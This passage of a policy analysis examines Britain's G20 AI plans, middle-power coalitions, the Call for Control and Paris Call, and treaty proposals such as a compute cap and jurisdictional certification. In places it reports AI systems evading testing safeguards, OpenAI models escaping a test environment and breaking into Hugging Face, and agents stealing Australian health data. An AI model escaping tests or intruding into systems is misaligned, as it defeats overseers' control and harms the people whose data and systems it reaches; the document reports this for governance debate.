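Some people in government see two stages to the plan, according to the Politico report relayed by enikos.gr. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI, many of which are already under discussion or in development. The AI companies could largely police these standards themselves. A formal global agreement on regulation might follow, but officials know less about what it would contain and expect resistance from the United States, China or both.

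There is a good argument for agreeing on how to measure models' behaviour before negotiating regulation. Governments can agree on how to measure whether a model evades its overseers without agreeing on what to do if it does. A later law or treaty could then refer to the agreed method, which would leave less to negotiate. An early demand for regulation might also deter the two countries whose developers matter most from joining.

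Even the first stage may be slow. Andrew Strait, who led work on societal resilience at AISI until August 2026, said fully developed standards would take years. A G20 text could endorse a list of topics or an outline, but that would leave most technical disagreements unresolved.

Self-policing is a bigger problem. Under the third guardrail, someone other than the developer is supposed to check how the developer manages risk, yet in the first stage developers would do most of the checking themselves. Some in the industry would be happy to stop at that stage. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters at the September meeting that companies, not public officials, should be responsible for product safety. If G20 leaders announced standards in Manchester and AI companies said they were following them, governments might feel less pressure to move on to regulation. Britain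 could reduce that risk by asking members to agree from the start that independent testers will use the standards too, even if each country chooses its own testers.

### The Carolina Principles

Britain will inherit existing G20 work on emerging technologies. On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, approved *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) and a longer statement on innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called it "a historic moment of unity". Leaders are due to consider formally adopting the principles in Miami, so Burnham will probably take over the presidency just after they have endorsed a lighter approach to regulation.

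The principles are non-binding and cover new technologies in general. Ministers say they aim to fund research, help companies bring products to market and encourage people to use them. They agree to apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate, to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and to consider what society loses when adoption is delayed. International cooperation is voluntary, and each country keeps control of its own policy.

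The final text of the principles does not rule out new AI regulators, although press reports described it as a call to avoid them. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official's statement that the United States would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. The principles' preference for existing sector rules also weighs against new regulators, but a government that finds a real gap can still create one to fill it without breaching the principles.

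Burnham has more room to broker an agreement than the headlines suggest. He can argue that a model capable of building its own successor is a novel problem, because it isn't obviously the responsibility of a medicines or banking regulator. G20 ministers also agreed to update existing frameworks when technical capabilities change, and to promote results-based standards, including international ones. In the accompanying statement, they encouraged members to advance "measurement science for AI", which is close to what AISI does.

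| Guardrail | A version that could pass under both texts | A version that would conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control | A shared aim, with standards for monitoring and shutting down models that each state applies itself | An international body with power to halt training |
| Openness | A common definition of an incident, national reporting rules and voluntary sharing between governments | A duty to send reports to an international authority |
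| Independent checks | Common test methods, used by existing bodies or by testers that companies invite | International approval before a model's release |
| Public benefit | Projects in health and science, with each state deciding whom to treat as a bad actor | A common list of banned users, or shared export limits |

Members would find it easiest to agree on public benefit. In September the ministers promised to use AI to improve healthcare, education and other public services, and Britain could reuse much of that language. The conflict would come if members tried to agree on bad actors.

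A G20 agreement has the best chance of adding something useful on openness. The September texts do not require developers to report incidents, but they do not stop a country from doing so, and governments have an obvious reason to learn quickly about attacks that might reach them next. After the September meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, told Bloomberg that recent attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely. A common definition of an incident and a single reporting form would not need a new regulator, although governments could still withhold incidents that embarrassed them.

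Independent checks would be harder to agree on. Ministers favoured voluntary, industry-led standards in the early stages of a technology, and declared that consumers would decide through free competition which AI models best met their needs. Consumers can judge whether a model writes good software, but they cannot easily find out whether it would help somebody build a weapon. That is a reason for outside testing, and possibly for delaying a release while it happens. An American negotiator could reply that delay has drawbacks, which ministers have just agreed to consider. Members could settle the argument by leaving out any power to delay a release, but then the checks would protect people only if developers chose to act on the results.

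Members would probably accept the principle of human control, because it is hard to imagine a government arguing against it. They would find it harder to agree on who could order a company to stop, and on what evidence. Burnham could give up everything in the table's last column and still secure all four headings, which would give governments something to build on. But if he also gave up the common definition of an incident and the shared test methods, the Compact would add little to the Carolina Principles except a warning.

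### Are the plans vague and rushed?

Critics have complained about the lack of detail. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs the all-party parliamentary group on AI, said that the four principles needed a great deal more work. An unnamed Labour MP called the approach a mess and claimed that neither the Chinese nor the US government knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Politico reported both comments, and enikos.gr relayed its report.

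The same report supports the charge of haste. A person familiar with the preparations said Burnham and his team were still working on the guardrails over the weekend before the Monday hearing. Some officials suspected that he simply needed an announcement for a 90-minute session with MPs. His interest in the subject is also recent. In the summer of 2026, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself.

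Burnham's allies say that he changed his mind as reports of rapid progress accumulated, and that the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions made the danger clear to him. A senior official insisted that Burnham makes major interventions only on subjects he cares about and has thought through. Liz Kendall, who was technology secretary until the government abolished her department that summer, said ministers had discussed putting AI at the centre of the G20 presidency before Burnham took office. His UN speech also came more than two months before the hearing.

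These replies are fairly convincing about his sincerity and the choice of the G20, but they do not make the guardrails any clearer. Some vagueness is useful at the start of a negotiation that needs everyone's consent, because a detailed British draft would give Washington and Beijing more to reject. By the March sherpa meeting, that vagueness will be a handicap, because negotiators cannot settle a definition or a deadline that nobody has proposed. The standards AISI has promised to publish before Miami would be a first answer to the critics.

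One senior figure familiar with the government's discussions told Politico that Britain needed an approach "almost" like a coalition of the willing, in which governments that agree go ahead together without waiting for unanimity. Another said that success would be a huge victory for the middle powers.

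## The case for a coalition of middle powers

A coalition would let middle powers that already agree on safeguards start work without waiting for the whole G20. Middle powers face the dangers of frontier models but have little say in how developers build them. The Armenian news site mitk.am reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the UN in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and stolen health data.

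### What middle powers have to offer

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes four strategies for middle powers. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align itself with a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. Few middle powers can compete by spending more. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to the Chatham House paper.

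A coalition of middle powers would build data centres together, align its members' rules, and bargain as a group with AI companies and the superpowers. It would start with some useful assets. Chatham House points out that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral develop their own models, and the EU already has common rules on AI. But an asset helps the coalition only if the member that has it is willing to use it for the group, and the Dutch government might not want to risk ASML's sales to win safety promises for everyone else.

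Canada has been among the keenest supporters of the idea. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 for coalitions that form issue by issue. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer. In a later speech in London, Solomon called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build secure, democratic technology as well as govern it. Chatham House, which hosted him, urged Britain to help drive coordination among these countries.

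Britain had made a similar offer in April 2026, before Burnham took office. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with France, Germany, Canada and other middle powers, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI had just shown that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work. She said the cooperation would not weaken relations with the United States, home of the five cloud companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

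Supporters expect a smaller group to agree faster. In a March paper on AI crises, Chatham House (2026) called international coordination close to impossible while the US and China put national advantage first, and advised states to prepare for a crisis that might break the deadlock. A coalition could have tests and reporting rules ready for such a crisis. But small groups can be slow too. Politico, relayed by enikos.gr, reported that the coalition of the willing for Ukraine had spent nearly two years on post-war security arrangements that still did not exist.

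### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, the day before Burnham's UN speech, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the largest middle-power statement on frontier AI so far. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and the signatories. After warning that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems, the leaders made three requests:

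- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and be more transparent, including by sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
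- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Twenty-two people signed the statement, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The president or head of government signed for Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. Both Stubb and his prime minister, Petteri Orpo, signed for Finland. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, probably because two people signed for Finland. Neither Britain nor France is on the Finnish list of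 21 September, although the statement remained open to other leaders.

The Call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that it sets no thresholds and creates no testing regime. A company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors, so the first request would require national laws. The Call also does not limit the speed of development, though according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Støre said on the day that the most advanced models should develop only as fast as people could keep control of them.

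Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that companies would carry on during the years it took to negotiate a global agreement. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he called on governments to enforce existing laws. His objection is strongest against the third request. Governments could start sharing incident reports without a global agreement.

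Seven weeks later, a smaller group promised more in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments backing it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the Call for Control. Ten companies also signed the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

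The Paris signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers promised ways to shut down their models, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale cross-border harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

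Google and Meta did not sign Macron's Paris Call. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that Burnham took part remotely and offered AISI's expertise. However, Britain did not sign.

### Why Britain stayed out

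The British government does not appear to have publicly explained why it has stayed out of the Call for Control. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* said the Cabinet Office had been approached for comment but included no reply. In a news story translated by mitk.am, an unnamed person familiar with the government's thinking told the reporter that ministers feared formal agreements at this stage might alienate the White House.

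Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said that AISI's special access to American models was partly why the government would want to stay in "lock step" with Washington. But he saw no reason not to sign the Call, and suggested that Britain do so and then offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply it.

When Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025, Downing Street insisted that the decision "isn't about the US", according to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Britain objected that the statement did not adequately address national security and lacked practical clarity. The first objection would be hard to make to the Call for Control, which is mostly about dangerous models, but the second would be easier because the Call does not specify who should test what.

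### Testing together and accepting each other's results

The simplest thing a coalition could do is pool its testing. One institute might specialise in cyberattacks and another in biological misuse, or several might run the same test to compare results. Five of the Network's ten founding members (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU) are also behind the Call for Control, so the group would not have to start from nothing. Singapore's institute helps develop evaluation tools, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

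Britain would contribute AISI, whose expertise Burnham has already offered to other countries. But AISI would lose some control over who sees its findings. Developers might then share less with it, especially if they expected twenty governments to read about weaknesses they had not yet fixed.

Having more testers would not by itself secure more access. Anthropic did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to AISI or any other institute outside the United States before release, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by the Greek news site reporter.gr. A developer would find it harder to refuse a joint request from several governments than one from Britain alone, but it might still need the US government's permission to grant access.

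Members could go further and recognise each other's evaluations. Suppose Canada required an independent test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and AISI had already run one. Under mutual recognition, Canadian officials would accept AISI's result and the developer would not have to repeat the test. This would save money and limit the number of people handling a dangerous model.

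For that to work, the two countries would first have to agree on what to measure and how. Each would have to check that the other's testers were competent, perhaps by repeating a sample of their work. They would also need a rule for when to reject a result, for example if the developer had changed the model after the test.

Even then, countries could recognise each other's test results more easily than each other's decisions about release. Britain and Canada could agree on how often a model helped with an attack but disagree about whether that made it too dangerous to release. Their renewed partnership aims only at recognition of security practices. The Network's guidance so far covers only automated tests, so members would probably find it hardest to accept one another's results on AI agents, even though agents have caused some of the most worrying incidents.

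Britain could contribute methods that other testers already know, but it would give up some freedom to ignore foreign results it disliked. Developers would gain little at first from British recognition of foreign test results, because British law requires no tests that these results could replace.

### Buying together

A coalition could also buy computing power and AI services together. The shared contract could require the supplier to provide test results, give evaluators access and report incidents. These conditions would need no new law, and a company that refused them would lose only the government contract.

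Britain would have some money to contribute to a coalition. In 2026 the government's Sovereign AI Unit had £500 million to invest, partly through procurement, and ministers had set aside £100 million to buy chips for public data centres, according to Particle.news' *UK Pitches Sovereign AI With Middle‑Power Allies Ahead of June Hardware Plan*. But as part of a coalition, ministers might have to accept a Canadian or French chip company when they would rather favour a British one.

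Many governments would also like to buy together because they worry about American access to their data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies based in the United States to hand over data that they store abroad, and Chatham House reports growing concern about this even among America's allies. A joint contract with an American company would not override the Act, so members who wanted to escape it would have to buy from a non-American company and could end up with less capable models.

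### Sharing incidents and setting conditions for sale

Sharing incident reports ought to be easier, and a lack of agreement in principle has evidently not been the obstacle. In May 2024, the UK government announced that governments at Seoul had agreed their institutes would monitor specific "AI harms and safety incidents". More than two years later, the Call for Control was still asking governments for shared reporting, and the Paris signatories planned only to study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation.

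A shared system would need levels of secrecy as well as a common definition of an incident. A report might describe an unrepaired weakness in hospital software, and Britain would be more willing to send that report to Canada than to Kazakhstan. Britain could offer its experience of investigating AISI's own incident and its links with close intelligence partners, but it would lose the option of keeping an embarrassing failure quiet. It would also need companies to report incidents before it had much to share. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said the government will consider legislation to require such reports.

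The most ambitious option is for members to set common conditions for market entry. A developer could sell a frontier model in any member country only if, for example, independent experts had tested it and the developer had promised to report incidents. A developer that might ignore one small country would have more to lose if twenty acted together, and it would find one set of conditions cheaper to meet than twenty.

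Britain would bring its AI market, the world's third largest according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. It could no longer admit a model that the other members had rejected, and British customers might have to wait longer for new products. Ministers seem doubtful about the approach. The government rejected a proposed "kill switch" in September 2026, saying that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

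The government is right that a sales ban would not stop a determined developer. Conditions of sale are meant instead to influence companies that want to keep their customers, which may then test a model before releasing it anywhere. They would do little about an open-weight model whose developer did not need to sell it. Eight of the countries behind the Call belong to the EU, which already has its own law, so any common conditions would probably follow European rules that Britain no longer helps to write.

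### Do the members want the same things?

Critics doubt that such different governments can keep working together once doing so requires sacrifices. The United Arab Emirates signed the Call, but it was also the first international partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme, and Chatham House cites the country as an example of successful alignment with the United States. Japan prefers to hedge between suppliers. At the Paris meeting, its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more cooperation on evaluation but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

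The same countries also join American projects. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, according to Brookings, an American think tank. The EU joined only in June 2026, after initial opposition from France. Brookings sees this as evidence that Europe is divided and that middle powers readily turn to Washington when they have no framework of their own. Germany, Canada and Australia also belong to the G20, whose ministers endorsed the light-touch Carolina Principles less than three weeks before the three countries' leaders called for mandatory testing.

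Supporters can reply that the members need a common interest only in the task at hand. The UAE and Germany both rely on American models, so both have good reason to want to know whether those models are dangerous, even if they disagree about democracy or data protection. This argument is strong for testing and incident reports. It is weaker for joint buying, because each government has its own companies to promote, and weakest for conditions on market entry, because one member could attract business by relaxing them.

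The coalition may also have fewer members if its commitments become more demanding. Twenty countries signed the request in September, but only six had signed the Paris commitments when Canada published the list. The comparison is rough because different hosts drew up the two texts and both stayed open to new members. It still suggests that a working coalition would be much smaller than the Call's list of signatories.

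### Would a coalition provoke Washington?

Two days before the Call, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Britain has more reason than most signatories to worry about his reaction. AISI depends on American developers for its work, while Norway has no comparable institute. The AI alliance that Burnham announced at the UN also ties British defence officials to American ones. If Washington took offence, Britain could lose cooperation that a middle-power coalition could not replace.

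Some signs suggest this fear is excessive. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in Macron's meeting, and three of the largest American AI companies signed its declaration. Australia and Canada, which like Britain share intelligence with the US, both signed the Call. Chatham House adds that collective action makes it harder for a superpower to isolate or coerce one country.

Staying close to Washington has not guaranteed British access either, as Mythos 5.1 showed. But the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who represents Britain in UN initiatives on AI, told a reporter, whose story mitk.am translated, that France, Canada and the EU would squeeze Britain out if they could.

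The risk of American retaliation depends on what the coalition does. Washington would have little reason to punish Britain for comparing test methods with Canada or warning Australia about a rogue AI agent, since Britain already has agreements with both countries. Setting common conditions on the sale of American models, however, would directly challenge the administration's policy. Britain could share test methods and warnings without joining in those conditions, provided the other members did not insist on both.

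## The case for a treaty and an international agency

People who want a treaty argue that obligations can hold only if they bind every serious developer, because a company that spends six extra months on safety may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A coalition of middle powers could test models and share warnings, but most frontier developers would remain outside its jurisdiction.

In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt describes AI companies that each feel compelled to speed up because their competitors are. He recalls that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hassabis has good commercial reasons to carry on without a treaty, but one that bound his competitors would let him act on what he said.

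Governments have a similar problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a joint pause with China might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

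Supporters of a treaty disagree about what it should do. Some would let frontier development continue under licence or inspection. Others want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain, claims in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". Some of his allies disagree. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

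How much a government should give up to prevent a catastrophe depends partly on how likely it thinks one is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Most respondents gave a lower chance, and a government that agreed with them might prefer licensing.

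### The options in 2023

Most current designs go back to a list that Ho and colleagues published in July 2023, before any government had an AI safety institute. They described four possible bodies: an expert commission to agree on the science, a governance organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to develop advanced AI and spread access to it, and a joint project for safety research.

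The UN has since created something like the commission. Other authors have written detailed proposals for a governance organisation, which differ mainly in whether an international body would inspect companies itself or leave inspections to governments. The remaining two bodies are versions of what people now call a "CERN for AI".

### An inspection agency on the nuclear model

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, expressed support that year for an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Call for Control has since asked governments to explore an institution that could enable verification.

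States would join such an agency by ratifying a treaty. Each would then declare its large data centres and the biggest training runs in them, and require its developers to meet agreed safety standards. The agency's inspectors would visit the data centres to check the declarations. If the treaty included licensing, developers would also need the agency's approval before starting a large training run.

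The weak point is enforcement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) points out that the IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act. The United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions, so an AI agency that relied on it could expose a breach by either country but could not expect the Council to punish it. Exposure would still be useful, because the other country would know it was no longer bound to hold back and could threaten to resume its own training.

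Secrecy would be a serious obstacle to creating the agency. Ho and colleagues expect states to fear that inspections would reveal secrets to their adversaries, and suggest strict information security and automated monitoring as partial solutions. They also warn that negotiations over verification are always difficult and often fail.

An agency might also work too slowly. It would have to decide which models to control, and a model at the frontier one year may be free to download the next. Ho and colleagues suggest that it could rely on faster expert bodies, and that a small group of frontier states could deal with urgent risks first. But other countries can be harder to recruit later if they had no part in writing the rules.

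### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues designed a system that would keep foreign inspectors out of AI companies. They call it jurisdictional certification, and it would work in four steps:

1. States set up an International AI Organization and agree minimum standards for civilian frontier AI.
2. Each state passes laws that apply the standards and gives a domestic regulator the job of supervising its companies.
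3. The organisation examines the state's laws and supervision. If they are good enough, it certifies the state, but not any particular company or model.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to sell those states specialised chips.

Any state could join, and a state that let its standards slip would lose its certificate and some of its trade. The fourth step, refusing imports from uncertified states, could be a condition of certification. If Brazil had a certificate but went on importing cheap software from an uncertified neighbour, it would lose that certificate, and the other members would have to shut out Brazilian products as well. Sanctions usually fail because each country would like the others to bear the cost, but under this rule a country could safely avoid enforcing them only if many others did the same.

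The proposal protects companies' secrets better than an inspection agency does. OpenAI would answer to an American regulator without showing its code to anyone from China. Poorer countries without the staff to supervise companies could ask the organisation to do it for them. But China and the United States would have to trust each other's regulators based only on the organisation's judgement.

The proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues thought arms control would take longer and civilian rules could come first. A government that disliked those rules might escape them by taking over a frontier project.

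States would first have to agree which models the standards covered. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define the class of models they govern. Fifteen of those rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces, and only the EU and South Korea add a numerical trigger. Almost all 20 jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, so they could probably agree on the subject matter of the standards sooner than on when the standards should apply.

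Much also depends on whether the United States is certified. If it weren't, members would have to shut out American AI and goods that relied on it, which would probably hurt countries such as Britain more than the United States. The threat of exclusion works well against a small country that wants to trade with large ones, but would probably work less well against the United States.

Trager and colleagues hoped that a summit would start the process and that states would agree on the organisation's structure within six months. States set no such deadline at the Bletchley summit a few months later, and they have not created the organisation at any of the three summits since.

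### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European physics laboratory, lets countries share equipment that few could afford alone. Ho and colleagues used it as the precedent for a safety project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Governments would join by contributing money and staff. The project would not regulate anyone, so it could start without a treaty on companies' conduct. But it would need their permission to study their models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the places where dangerous models are built.

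The more ambitious partnership that Ho and colleagues described would build or buy frontier models and share them with its members. It could offer access to countries that accepted stricter regulation, and a state that expected to share in the technology would have less to fear from falling behind. The partnership could also use its models to find and repair security weaknesses before attackers found them.

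Members would have to protect the models from theft, and the laboratory's governing board would check that they did. A member that broke the rules could lose its access. But companies outside the laboratory would not be bound by its rules and would face no penalty for racing ahead. A joint laboratory therefore doesn't solve the problem of competition unless governments also restrict private development. Without those restrictions, it would be one more competitor, and a weak one unless its members could match private investment in American AI.

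Whoever controlled a successful laboratory would have a great deal of power. Ho and colleagues think that a neutral coalition with its own technology could offset the power of rival states. This is plausible if many countries share control, but each of them would then want access to the models, and wider access makes theft and misuse more likely. Scher and colleagues would delay such a project. They list a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending a halt.

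### A cap on training

The compute-cap paper of November 2023 criticised the shortage of concrete draft treaties and offered text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Two years later, Scher and colleagues published a much fuller draft that limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

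| Training compute | What the MIRI draft would require |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the code, data and expected compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
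| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ban would be severe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could improve them much.

The draft treaty is intended for worldwide membership under American and Chinese leadership. The two countries would form the first Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body under a director-general would run the system day to day. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each member would have to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared sites that inspectors could visit. A cluster counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

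The training limits determine the size of the permitted cluster. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that speed, someone who hid a cluster just small enough to avoid inspection would need nearly two years to reach 10²⁴.

This protection would fade if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, the same hidden cluster could match the capability of today's banned run in about eleven weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could watch for breaches through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

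A state that broke the treaty, or stayed outside it and tried to build superintelligence, would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could take further action to disrupt the project, which could presumably include sabotage or military force. Chips gathered in known places would be easier to disable, according to the proposal.

The draft treaty could adapt faster than most treaties. In an emergency, the director-general could change a compute threshold immediately, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The draft would also require companies to give up a great deal of secrecy. Inspectors could not take data away, and the site would log their access, but technical staff would still see a company's training code. The draft acknowledges the risk of leaks and accepts that the United States would give up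 its lead.

They also admit that governments could abuse a system that monitors chips and researchers. They reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, with little public oversight. Even if that is right, the draft would give two governments a veto over frontier AI everywhere. Other countries could speak at the Council if its two members invited them.

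The draft is also out of date. Scher and colleagues thought it could work if governments adopted it at once, and advised stopping before anyone had trained dangerous models. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A cap on new training would leave such models in use. Scher and colleagues accept that if existing models could cause a catastrophe, governments would also need to control how people use them, which would require more intrusive checks. They also concede that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist, and repeat this in the version they published in July 2026. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding the limits later.

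### ControlAI's route to a ban

ControlAI would start with national laws. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence, restrict the "precursors" that could lead to it, and have Britain lead negotiations on an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a version in the Commons on 8 September 2026. Miotti wants countries to make bilateral agreements before they attempt a global one. In an article for Persuasion, he argued that governments could monitor a ban because advanced AI depends on a large industrial process that leaves traces.

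The British bill defines superintelligence by its capabilities. The definition, as quoted by Mondaq, covers AI able to seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This describes the danger better than a numerical threshold would, but nobody can confidently apply it to a model that has not been trained yet. It might also cover too many systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) makes this complaint about a similar American bill, citing its sponsors' statements that AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

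The American bill would pause the development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That threshold is ten times MIRI's limit, so even people who want to stop superintelligence would have a lot to negotiate. Neither chamber of Congress has passed the bill.

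### The UN panel and dialogue

Governments could build on two bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 to deal with non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who do not represent their countries. They produce an annual report that is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel presents this report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. The Assembly planned the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

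The panel could help governments agree on what a treaty should prevent, but it has no right to examine a company's models. Ho and colleagues saw two difficulties for such a body. Governments may try to influence its conclusions, and the body has much less research to draw on than climate scientists do. A recent assessment by the UN's climate panel used 14,000 papers. Britain could help with the shortage of research by giving the AI panel more of AISI's test results, including unpublished ones, if developers agreed.

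The Dialogue gives every UN member, including the many that belong to neither the G20 nor the Network, a place to discuss a treaty. It cannot adopt binding rules, and any negotiation would need a separate mandate from governments.

### The Council of Europe convention

Britain was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, on 5 September 2024 (Eunews, 2024). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU.

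Parties to the Council of Europe's AI treaty must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must match their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm and protect the integrity of elections, according to the Greek news site newsbeast.gr. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* adds that they must provide for transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content. People whose rights an AI system violates should have a legal remedy.

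These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option in a declaration recorded by Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. Article 3 also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is excluded too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

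Because of the research exemption, the convention doesn't cover most of what worries supporters of a frontier treaty. A company could train a very dangerous model in private without the convention applying. If an AI agent escaped from a test and stole people's health records, the exception for harmful testing might bring the test under the convention, but only after the damage was done.

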